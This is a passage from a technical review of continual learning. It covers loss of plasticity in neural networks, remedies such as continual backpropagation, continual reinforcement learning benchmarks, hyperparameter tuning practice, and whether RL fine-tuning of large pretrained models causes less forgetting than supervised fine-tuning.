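| PackNet | 1 million, plus at most 4 bits per weight | When a task ends, and which task to perform |
| LPG-FTW | 5 million for L and 50 for the recipes, plus 25 trillion for A, or 25 million with diagonal curvature | Which task it is, in training and in use |

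In the two replay methods, the saved data usually takes up far more memory than the network. Kessler and colleagues, for example, kept a million steps of experience, each with an image, for four small games.

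## Why can a neural network lose the ability to learn?

Most of the methods above protect what a network already knows, but a network can keep every old skill and still become bad at learning new ones. Suppose the warehouse robot has trained on fifty combinations of load and floor. On the fifty-first, it reaches a delivery rate of 0.6, while a robot with a fresh network reaches 0.8 after the same amount of practice. The first robot has lost plasticity, so its forward transfer has turned negative even though its forgetting score may be zero. Progressive networks avoid this problem because they start a fresh column for every task, but any method that keeps training the same weights is vulnerable to it.

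### Experiments that ran long enough

Psychologists described the effect in small networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration with modern methods in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of two-way choices, such as cats against houses. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score meant worse learning. Networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

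In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on all the earlier images, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Up to 40 kinds, its earlier training helped. After that it fell behind a network retrained from scratch on the same images, and its final accuracy was 5% lower.

The experiment closest to the warehouse used a simulated ant-like robot, which earned reward for walking forwards. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps, drawing a new value between 0.02 and 2.00. The ant learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for only about 3 million steps before collapsing, and after 20 million steps it was failing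 in every episode. Experiments with this robot usually stop at 3 million steps, which may be why few people had noticed the collapse.

The constant-friction collapse combines both failures, since the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn it. Some of the damage came from the settings of Adam, the optimiser that PPO uses. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. With the standard settings, the size estimate reacts much more slowly than the average, so a sudden large gradient causes a very large change in the weights. Making both react at the same speed reduced the severity of the failure on changing friction, but performance still declined after the first two friction changes.

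### Proposed causes and how to measure them

Dohare and colleagues reason that only the learner's weights differ between the first task and the thousandth, so the small random weights at the start must have some useful property that training destroys. There are several candidates for this property.

One reason is that some units become inactive. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative for every example in the data, the unit passes back no gradient and its incoming weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it output zero on all of 2,000 random images. In a sequence of 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to 25% of the units died under plain gradient descent and about 60% under Adam. Some other types of unit never output exactly zero. For these,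 researchers divide a unit's average activity by the average for its layer and call the unit dormant if the result is below a threshold such as 0.01.

Another candidate is weight growth, measured as the average absolute value of the weights. Large weights can distort the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The high-curvature direction limits the step size to less than 0.02. At a step size of 0.01, the error in the low-curvature direction halves about every 69 steps. If the curvature in that direction falls to 0.01, halving takes about 6,900 steps. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, has then risen from 100 to 10,000. Some researchers instead count how many directions still have noticeable curvature, because a network has trouble learning along flat ones.

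Units can also become redundant. To detect this, one records the outputs of a layer on many examples as a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along each independent direction. With p_k as the k-th singular value's share of their sum,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If their shares of the sum are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.2, so a single unit could produce nearly all of that layer's output.

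All these measures tend to worsen as plasticity declines, but none is a reliable gauge of it. In Dohare and colleagues' tests, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, led to about the same number of dead units, weight size and effective rank as plain training, yet plasticity fell further. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) found similar mismatches in language models. In a model with 106 million parameters, the weights shrank for twelve rounds of training after learning had begun to deteriorate. In one with 53 million, they grew while learning was still improving. A model with 12 million parameters, the worst affected of the three examined most closely, stopped accumulating dormant units early, but its learning kept deteriorating.

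### What is proved about small or idealised networks

Two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output for every input and receive the same gradient, so each training step changes them equally and they remain identical. A layer of 100 units made up of 50 such pairs has no more usable capacity than a layer of 50 units. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that gradient descent cannot separate exact clones, whatever the data, or revive units that are saturated on every input they receive. They also argue that learning a compact set of features, which helps on the current task, pushes a network towards having cloned and saturated units.

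The theorem explains why a network stays trapped, but real units are rarely exact copies, and a new task may bring inputs that reactivate a dead unit. The traps also seem easy to leave. In small networks, one step with random noise 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start separating the clones, although vision transformers then moved only a short way from the trap. Joudaki and colleagues do not fully analyze how stable the traps are and leave that question open.

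Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, deal with units that are nearly identical. Their network has two ReLU units and two inputs. The first task draws the units towards the same direction, and the second rewards them for pointing in opposite directions. If the angle between the units is δ, one is on and the other off for only a fraction δ/π of inputs. Only those inputs push the units apart, while training on all the others draws them closer on average. With b examples per step, step size η and weight decay λ (a constant pull of all weights towards zero), the expected number of useful examples in all future training is roughly

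bδ / (πλη)

With b = 16, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.05, an angle of 0.001 gives about 100 useful examples, enough to separate the units. At an angle of 0.000001 the number falls to about 0.1, so probably none will appear before the units have drawn even closer. Under the idealised dynamics, the first task reduces the angle tenfold about every 46,000 steps.

Zhao and colleagues prove that after long enough training on the first task, the network fails on the second with high probability, for a time that grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. A fresh network with the same settings learns the second task quickly. Gradient flow, the usual theoretical idealisation, takes infinitely small steps along the average gradient and wrongly predicts that the trained network will recover. The result proves plasticity loss only for about 1% of random starting weights in a network with six parameters.

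It also complicates the standard advice to keep weights small, because small weights seem to help with one problem while making another worse. In this network, weight decay makes the units converge so fast. In the digit experiments of Dohare and colleagues, L2 regularisation, which is nearly the same thing, reduced plasticity loss but left the network with a lower effective rank than plain training did.

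### Resetting units that do little

If gradient descent cannot restore lost variety, something else has to supply it. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, performs ordinary gradient descent and occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running utility for each hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

where h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A unit with output 0.2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 has a current contribution of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The unit with the lowest utility gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights become zero, so that it does not disturb the network's output at first. It would then have the lowest utility of all, so the algorithm exempts new units from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is rare. With 512 units in a layer and a rate of 0.00001 per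 step, it happens about once every 200 steps.

On the photograph tasks, the method kept its plasticity for all 5,000 tasks tested. On the last task it needed ten passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while a fresh network needed about 125, so it had also kept something useful from earlier tasks. On the sequence that grew to 100 kinds of image, it eliminated the loss of plasticity. On the ant with changing friction, little or no plasticity was lost, but only when the method was combined with slight L2 regularisation. Without that, the results depended heavily on the settings. L2 regularisation alone also prevented the collapse, but it had to be so strong that the ant's walking stayed mediocre.

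The evidence for continual backpropagation is entirely empirical. Joudaki and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to add randomness to gradient descent, but it does not show that continual backpropagation's way of adding it is sufficient. Dohare and colleagues' phrase "apparently indefinitely" extrapolates from long but finite runs. Their utility measure, which they call heuristic, uses only current data. A unit that matters for light loads may look useless during a month of heavy ones, so the method can discard old skills, and it has no protection against forgetting.

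Another remedy changes the units' response functions. In *Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) let a network learn these functions and add finer components to them when the training loss stops falling, so the method responds to a stall only after it has begun. They prove results about how well such functions can approximate a target and about recovering the ability to learn fine detail, but their setting is image classification rather than reinforcement learning.

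### Permanent and transient knowledge

An agent can also adapt quickly without asking one network to do all the adapting. In 2023, Nishanth Anand and Doina Precup proposed splitting the agent's estimate of future reward into two parts:

Q(s, a) = Q_permanent(s, a) + Q_transient(s, a)

The transient part learns fast, from the error in the combined estimate. Periodically, or at the end of a task, the agent moves the permanent part a little towards the sum of the two parts, then clears or shrinks the transient part. Suppose a robot's permanent value for driving to a loading bay is 5. Today the bay is blocked and the trip is worth 1, so the transient part learns −4. With a permanent learning rate of 0.1, the permanent value falls to 4.6 and the transient part returns to zero. If the bay reopens tomorrow, the robot starts from 4.6 instead of 1.

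The permanent and transient parts originally used the same features of the state. In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Anand and Precup (2026) keep a neural network for the permanent part but store the transient part in a set of tables. A hashing scheme tends to place similar observations in the same bin, where each has its own slot but also uses a little information from its neighbours. A correction for one observation therefore affects only similar ones. When a bin is full, the method removes the least recently used entry.

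They tested the agent on a small decision problem with photographs as observations, in which the rewarded actions changed every 100,000 steps without warning. It recovered faster than a standard value-learning network, and adding elastic weight consolidation or continual backpropagation to that network made little difference. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game, the agent reached a return of 15 within 150 million steps, while the standard network needed over 200 million.

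The method's convergence theorem applies only to a much simpler agent. Both parts must be linear in fixed features, the agent must evaluate a fixed policy, tasks must come independently from one distribution, and their boundaries must be visible. Under these and some technical conditions, the expected updates converge to a single pair of solutions, so using two sets of features does not make the estimates diverge. The theorem puts no limit on how long adaptation takes. It also requires learning rates that shrink towards zero, which poorly suit an agent in a changing world. Only experiments support the version with a neural network and tables. The photograph test had six phases, probably too few to show whether the permanent network would eventually lose plasticity.

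### One account of forgetting and plasticity loss

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, treat the two failures as effects of the same process. They ask how one training step on example u changes the model's confidence in example o. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

Δ(o, u) ≈ η ∇log π(o) · ∇log π(u)

Learning u also improves o if the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes the model forget some of o if they point in opposing directions. This forgetting may come from a few severe conflicts, which Ren and colleagues call collision, or from many slight ones that add up, which they call erosion. In their tests, skipping the most extreme updates reduced collision but had little effect on erosion.

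For plasticity, they set o equal to u and ask how much an example improves the model's performance on itself. They study language models, in which a final matrix w, the readout, turns internal features into scores for each possible next word. During training the error signal g has to pass back through this matrix to reach the rest of the network. Their measure of how much gets through is

R = average of ‖wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

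over examples from a given task. If a readout multiplies signals in one direction by 2 and in another by 0.1, R is 4 for a task that uses the first and 0.01 for a task that uses the second.

Ren and colleagues prove that when some constraint keeps the readout from growing, training on one task can weaken the directions that another task needs. In the extreme case of no overlap, R for the other task is multiplied by α² at every step. With α = 0.9999, about 14% of it remains after 10,000 steps. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and holds the other task's error signals fixed.

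Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of medical text. R declined for mathematics, programming and general questions, but not for medical text, and later versions of the model learned the first three more slowly. Restoring the original readout recovered part of the lost ability. Across models and tasks, the drop in R had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benefit of restoring the readout. This is better evidence than a list of symptoms because intervening on the proposed cause had the predicted effect. But the tests used language models rather than reinforcement learning agents, and the researchers acknowledge that the readout is not the only source of plasticity loss.

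### Can anyone tell in advance?

R comes closest to giving early warning that a network is losing the ability to learn, but computing it requires examples of the future task. Zhao and colleagues' formula for a two-unit network predicts failure well in simulations of that network, but nobody has an equivalent formula for a large network.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried to predict the onset from size alone. They trained language models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, began to get worse right after the first round of eight languages. The larger ones improved at first and then got worse too. The onset, counted in blocks of 5 billion tokens, roughly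 followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the word-embedding table. Doubling the size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models last longer but gain less than proportionally. For a billion parameters the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which is an extrapolation to three times the largest model tested. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all the languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary.

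The formula was fitted to eight models with the same design and training recipe, and some of them lie well off the fitted line. Applying it to a robot would be risky because a robot's data also depend on its own behaviour. An operator can still use the same test by setting one load aside, regularly training a copy of the robot's network on it, and comparing the result with that of a fresh network trained on the same load. This reveals a decline once it has started but doesn't predict when the next one will start.

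## How well do neural agents learn over long task sequences?

An operator can check how one robot is doing by setting one load aside. To compare learning methods, researchers run them all on the same sequence of tasks. The best-known sequence for robots dates from 2021, and later suites test rather different things.

### Ten robot-arm tasks, learned twice

*Continual World* gives a simulated robot arm ten tasks, including hammering, closing a window and unplugging a peg, then repeats them in the same order. The agent observes only twelve numbers, which give the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects. These numbers do not identify the task, so the agent also receives a task label, and its network has a separate output layer for each of the twenty stages. All the methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements.

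MAS and VCL penalise changes to important weights, much as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does, but they measure importance differently. L2 penalises changes to all weights equally. Perfect Memory stores all past experience and keeps training on it. A-GEM adjusts each update so that it does not conflict with examples from earlier tasks. Fine-tuning continues training with no protection against forgetting. The table gives averages over the 20 stages and 20 runs. Its first column of figures is final success plus forgetting.

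| Method | Success just after training | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| L2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| VCL | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

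Fine-tuning and A-GEM learned most of the twenty tasks and then forgot nearly all of them. Their final score of 0.05 is what an agent would get if it could do only the last task. EWC forgot almost nothing but had learned less to begin with. This accounts for nearly all of the gap between its final score and that of PackNet, which freezes some weights after each task. Perfect Memory learned little, so its low forgetting score of 0.07 does not show that it retains tasks well.

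PackNet even did better than an agent trained on all the tasks at once, which reached 0.65, or 0.51 without a correction for the tasks' different reward scales. The designers suspect that this agent did worse because the different scales interfere with each other, which does not happen when tasks come one at a time.

Replay's failure is surprising because the replay method CLEAR had done much better than EWC on Atari games. Perfect Memory does not imitate old outputs as CLEAR does, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. The designers suspect that the problem lies in the critic, which estimates future reward. An agent needs its critic only during training, so for methods such as EWC they protected the actor and let the critic forget. With replay they could not separate the two.

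Forward transfer was the designers' main interest, and here the results are poor. To see how much was possible, they trained the arm on pairs of tasks, one after the other, and found the best single predecessor that the sequence offered for each task. An agent that gained as much from its whole past as from that one predecessor would score 0.46. The best methods reached about 0.20. Most were below zero, which means that their agents would have learned faster from scratch. (The score can fall below −1. If a fresh agent averages 0.6 over its training and an experienced one averages 0, it is (0 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = −1.5.)

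Forward transfer fell for every method on the second pass through the ten tasks, even though the agents had already trained on each one. It dropped from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. Loss of plasticity may be one reason. Another may be that the agent empties its store of experience whenever the task changes and starts again with random actions. Agents that trained on the same task twice in a row gained more from the first round when they kept the store, or when they explored with the current policy instead of at random.

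Scores on this benchmark also depend on its version. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that the original robot tasks had faults in their reward function, which a later version corrected. In that version the agent observes 39 numbers instead of 12, so its scores cannot be compared with PackNet's 0.80.

COOM, a suite from 2023, uses the first-person video game Doom instead of robot arms. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) group it with other suites that switch between games that already take a lot of computation to run. This matters because continual learning experiments have to run longer than most.

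### Settings chosen with hindsight

*Continual World* chose each method's settings by its final average performance over the whole sequence. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) objects to this practice, which is normal in reinforcement learning. Someone installing a learning controller in a water treatment plant may be able to test settings for a few weeks, but cannot run the plant for ten years, pick the best settings and then start the ten years again.

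Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, the amount of random exploration and the size of the replay memory. The deep Q-network (DQN), one of the simplest neural agents, has more than 14 of them, and they largely determine whether it learns quickly or cautiously. Mesbahi and colleagues propose limiting the search for good settings to the first k percent of the agent's lifetime. With k = 1 and a lifetime of 10 million steps, every combination of settings runs for 100,000 steps. A new agent then runs for all 10 million steps with the combination that performed best.

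In one test, a DQN moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. In another, it balances a pole on a cart, and the rules never change. With one-percent tuning, the agent's performance collapsed on both tasks after the 100,000 steps that the tuning covered.

The explanation is that a short trial favours agents that learn fast. In the catching game, tuning on a short trial selected a learning rate of 0.001, whereas tuning over the full lifetime selected 0.0001. On the pole task, the short trial selected 1% random exploration instead of 10%. Unfamiliar changes cannot be the explanation, because the catching game's tuning period already contained ten swaps and the pole task has none.

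SAC had the same problem. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned it on the first 1% of a run in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half and run for the second. The tuned agent picked up walking more quickly than with the usual settings, but then hardly learned to run.

On both DQN tasks, lifetime performance improved as the tuning window grew. But even a window of 20% of the lifetime was too short in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid of coloured items where the rewards of some items switch every 150,000 steps. Although that window covered each set of rewards once, the tuned agent still did worse over its lifetime than one with standard settings.

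Remedies for plasticity loss made DQN and SAC much more robust to short tuning, although none worked well everywhere. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, was the most reliable remedy on the pole task but the worst in Jelly Bean World. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their random starting values worked best in Jelly Bean World, but the four-legged robot did even worse with it.

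The group's 2025 position paper, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, compares limited tuning with the usual practice of tuning over an agent's whole lifetime. With lifetime tuning, all the algorithms succeeded equally, so the test could not identify which were good at continual learning. Recent continual algorithms outperformed the standard ones when the researchers limited tuning to a fraction of the lifetime.

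The test may be unfair to standard agents, because an engineer who knows that a plant will run for years would not choose the settings that look best after a month. Mesbahi and colleagues also tried a more careful rule, which picks the settings whose worst run is best. It tended to choose lower learning rates and more exploration, and it helped somewhat in the catching game, but it did not prevent the collapse. Many engineers could also avoid the problem by running as many lifetimes as they like in a simulator, if the simulator resembles the plant over the whole period, including changes that nobody has foreseen.

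The objection suggests that PackNet would score below 0.80 in *Continual World* with settings chosen during the first task or two, but it does not show that PackNet would lose its lead with a smaller tuning budget.

### Foraging without task labels

Jelly Bean World uses more memory as the agent explores, so the experiment slows down as the agent gets better. Tang and colleagues designed Forager as a lighter alternative that runs at up to 100,000 frames per second. The agent moves around a grid whose edges wrap around and collects mushrooms, some of them poisonous. It usually sees only the squares around it. It receives no signal when the rewards change, and the task is not divided into episodes, so the agent is never returned to a starting point.

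An agent's field of view greatly affects how well it learns. In one test, slow-growing morels worth 30 points are on one side of a gap, and fast-growing oyster mushrooms worth 1 point are on the other. With a wide enough view, a DQN behaved almost exactly like a search program with full knowledge of the grid. It mostly ate oyster mushrooms and crossed the gap when the morels had grown back. With a view seven squares wide, it rarely crossed. With three or five squares, it wandered without seeking rewards.

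In the main test, two regions contain mushrooms that look alike, but at any time only one colour in one region is worth eating. Both the good region and the good colour change every 250,000 steps, which makes 40 periods over 10 million steps. Tang and colleagues tuned every agent on only 10% of the lifetime, or four periods. Some of them also raised the objection to lifetime tuning, so their study is not independent support for it.

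Over 30 runs, DQN's performance declined slightly. PPO, the algorithm that the simulated ant used when it collapsed, got much worse as the changes accumulated. Both agents were still learning, though badly. When the researchers stopped their learning halfway through, performance fell further, because each agent could then forage effectively only in the region that was good when learning stopped.

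Remedies for plasticity loss had uneven effects here too. Only pulling the weights towards their initial values helped both DQN and PPO, and it completely removed PPO's loss of plasticity. Anand and Precup's permanent and transient networks, in their original 2023 form, did not significantly help DQN. Tang and colleagues report that none of the remedies brought an agent close to the search program's performance.

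Memory helped more. When DQN received a running average of its recent rewards as an extra input, it did as well as it had with the best remedy. The best agent was a version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It showed no loss of plasticity and came very close to matching the search program. Its performance dropped significantly when the researchers stopped its learning, so it had not found one policy that suits all periods.

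Given this result, some of the decline attributed to plasticity loss in ordinary agents may instead come from having to relearn, after every change, what an agent with a memory could recognise.

The hardest version of Forager has no fixed set of tasks. Each of its four regions has its own species of mushroom, with rewards that fluctuate over time. Every 100 steps, a signal shows for 10 steps which region is best. After the agent eats 10,000 mushrooms of one species, another with a new colour and reward replaces it. Every version of PPO, including the recurrent one, stopped improving early in the 10 million steps and kept scoring below the search programs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the programs have access to the current rewards and the agents have to discover them by eating mushrooms.

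Tang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which recurrent PPO foraged reliably in a richer world, ForageWorld, a survival game with food, water and enemies. However, the agent learned from many parallel copies of the game, and its training used its exact position. A single robot in a warehouse may have neither advantage.

Two other suites from 2026 have more realistic or complex worlds but offer little evidence so far about which methods work. AgarCL uses the online game Agar.io, in which the agent competes with others, sees only part of the arena and faces changing dynamics. According to Tang and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated successful learning in it. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) simulates a two-wheeled robot with a camera, a bumper and a laser distance sensor, which follows lines and pushes objects. Changes in appearance and layout turn these two activities into many distinct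 tasks. The suite also has a robot arm with seven joints, which the agent controls either by choosing the position of the hand, as in Continual World, or by setting the joint angles.

### Ten properties in one agent

Each of these suites tests only part of what a long-lived agent would need. Meinert and colleagues propose ten properties that such an agent should have:

1. It learns throughout one uninterrupted life, without task labels or resets.
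2. It keeps useful abilities and stays able to learn.
3. It works within stated limits on storage, network size and computation.
4. It uses little computation on simple problems and more on complex ones.
5. It controls what it observes and how thoroughly it processes the observations.
6. It remembers over its whole life and can credit an action whose consequences come much later.
7. It acquires knowledge and skills before any reward depends on them.
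8. It has a model of the world that predicts the consequences of possible actions, with their uncertainty.
9. It weighs delays, risks and competing goals, and changes these judgements when priorities change.
10. It builds plans from reusable parts and can carry out several at once.

To their knowledge, no published evaluation has shown all ten properties in a single agent. They accept that existing methods may fully satisfy individual properties. They also say that having all ten is neither necessary for continual learning nor proof of it.

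Evidence of integration counts only under the conditions set by the first property. *Continual World* doesn't meet these conditions because it supplies task labels and rearranges the objects at the start of every episode. Forager meets them but tests only a few of the other properties. Its mushrooms also grow back, so most of the agent's mistakes have no lasting consequences.

The claim is probably true but hard to refute. Meinert and colleagues call their review of earlier work deliberately selective, and they do not assume that each property has a single numerical measure. Five of the nine authors work at FractalBrain, a London company in this field, and the paper proposes its own benchmark, so they have some interest in finding existing tests incomplete. The benchmark is a small persistent world that measures each ability separately instead of giving one total score. They note that such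 lists of properties have grown from five to seven and now ten, and they deny trying to set a target that every existing system must miss.

### What a benchmark score covers

Pan and colleagues point out that how to interpret a score depends on the benchmark's protocol, including the order of the tasks, how often the agent is evaluated and whether it can observe task boundaries. Task order is the hardest of these for a buyer to judge, because the warehouse's loads and floors will not come in the order a benchmark designer chose.

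*Continual World* arranges its ten tasks to make transfer vary a lot along the sequence. In the pairwise tests used to choose the order, the gain from earlier training varied more with the task being learned than with the task before it. Unplugging a peg, for instance, benefited from almost any predecessor. Similarity between tasks did not guarantee much transfer, since some tasks gained hardly anything even from earlier training on the same task. Harmful predecessors were rare, and the harm was small.

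Results on longer sequences are harder to predict from such pairs. The designers also tested sequences of three tasks in which the first helps a lot with the third. When an interfering task came between them, the agent gained less from the first, even with methods meant to prevent forgetting. The overall findings did not change when the designers tried another order of the ten tasks, or a sequence of 30. Order therefore seems to affect the results for individual tasks more than the overall comparison of methods, at least within this family of robot-arm tasks.

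Graham's master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), directly tests whether the similarity between tasks affects forgetting. An agent learned to reach a goal in a network of connected points in as few steps as possible, then trained on a second network whose similarity to the first varied. Graham then measured how well the agent could still do the original task. Over a hundred trials, forgetting fluctuated widely across degrees of similarity and complexity, but similarity had no statistically significant effect on its own.

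This result is weak evidence about neural agents, because Graham's agent stored its values in a table, where learning about one entry does not directly change the others. The similarity scores were also unevenly distributed, which can make a real effect harder to detect. Still, it gives a buyer no evidence that the similarity between two loads predicts forgetting.

PackNet's average success rate of about 0.80 therefore applies only to these tasks in this order, and to an agent given task labels, a known number of tasks, a million steps for each and settings chosen on the same sequence. The 90% interval, 0.79 to 0.82, reflects variation between repeated runs but not the effect of other tasks, another order or less tuning. To get a comparable figure for the warehouse robot, its operator would have to decide how much trial time it gets, choose settings within that time, and test it on several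 plausible orders of loads and floors.

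## Does reinforcement learning make large pretrained models forget?

The agents in these benchmarks start from random weights. Many developers now start from a large pretrained model, such as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, and train it further on their task. Such a model has many more abilities that it could forget. A company that teaches it to answer chemistry questions doesn't want it to get worse at writing code, and usually can't list everything the model could do before.

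Developers commonly do this further training in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers from people or from another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, determines which of them become more likely. The standard RL algorithm in this area is GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

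A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two out of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

In 2025, three research groups compared the two approaches and found that RL did much less damage to a model's other abilities.

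### The 2025 comparisons

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average drop in accuracy across the other two tasks, mathematics problems and two safety tests. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the puzzles by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it gained 25.5 percentage points on them and lost 36.4 points elsewhere. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it gained 60.4 points with no average loss elsewhere. On instruction following, the model gained more with SFT than with GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4), but it also lost more elsewhere (27.8 points against 3.4).

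A fair comparison has to account for training settings, because smaller training steps change a model less. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this more thoroughly. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with different settings on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. As RL improved the new skill, scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed. Under SFT, improvements came with losses on those benchmarks, most sharply in mathematics.

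Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to lifelong learning in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 2.3 points with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On a broad test of university-level questions about images, SFT lowered the model's score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. In a shorter sequence with a smaller model, mixing in 25% old data reduced forgetting under SFT from 4.4 points to 2.8, but forgetting under GRPO was only 0.4 points without any old data.

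One weakness of these results is that SFT used a learning rate ten times that of RL, though Shenfeld and colleagues' wide search suggests that this does not explain the whole gap. GRPO also learned less than SFT on some tasks, reaching 41.3% on questions about pathology images compared with 62.2% for SFT. RL did not always protect general knowledge, either. ReMax, another RL algorithm, lost 12.1 points on one general benchmark.

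### Why RL might change a model less

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers move during training. They measure this on the new task, as the average over its questions of

KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the starting model and π the fine-tuned one. To test the idea over hundreds of runs, they built a toy problem in which a small network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, while they checked how well it still recognised items of clothing. This KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer guide. Even when they weighted each change by its Fisher information, the measure of importance in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), it explained only 58% in the toy problem.

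RL is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers the current model has just produced, and this tends to keep the KL divergence small. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.3, a different correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If we keep only its correct answers, A has probability 0.75 and B has 0.25. This new policy is always right, and its KL divergence from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. No other policy that is always right comes closer. If an annotator always writes B, SFT leads to a policy that is also always right but has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.30. (The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one above, but in the toy problem it predicted forgetting almost as well.)

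Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL finds the correct policy closest to the starting model if two conditions hold. Each update must fit the reweighted answers almost exactly, and the available policies must form a family with a convenient geometry. They concede that neural networks generally do not meet the second condition. Even in the example, ordinary gradient steps do not reach the closest policy. If each answer has its own adjustable score, A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's, because the model produces A three times as often. A's final probability is therefore above the 0.75 it has under the closest policy. The result is still much closer to the starting model than a policy that always answers B.

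Experiments suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm. In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that were closest to the starting model's own answers, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing parts of the RL algorithm. GRPO usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but leaving it out made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that uses the reward directly instead of an advantage, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

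They disagree, however, about the role of KL divergence. Chen and colleagues report that it was not always linked to forgetting in their experiments. When they ran SFT on correct answers written by the starting model, the models still forgot a lot. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the KL explanation, because such training should lead to the correct policy closest to the starting model. Perhaps repeated training on a limited sample pushed the models past that policy. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the researchers generated fresh answers before each pass through the data.

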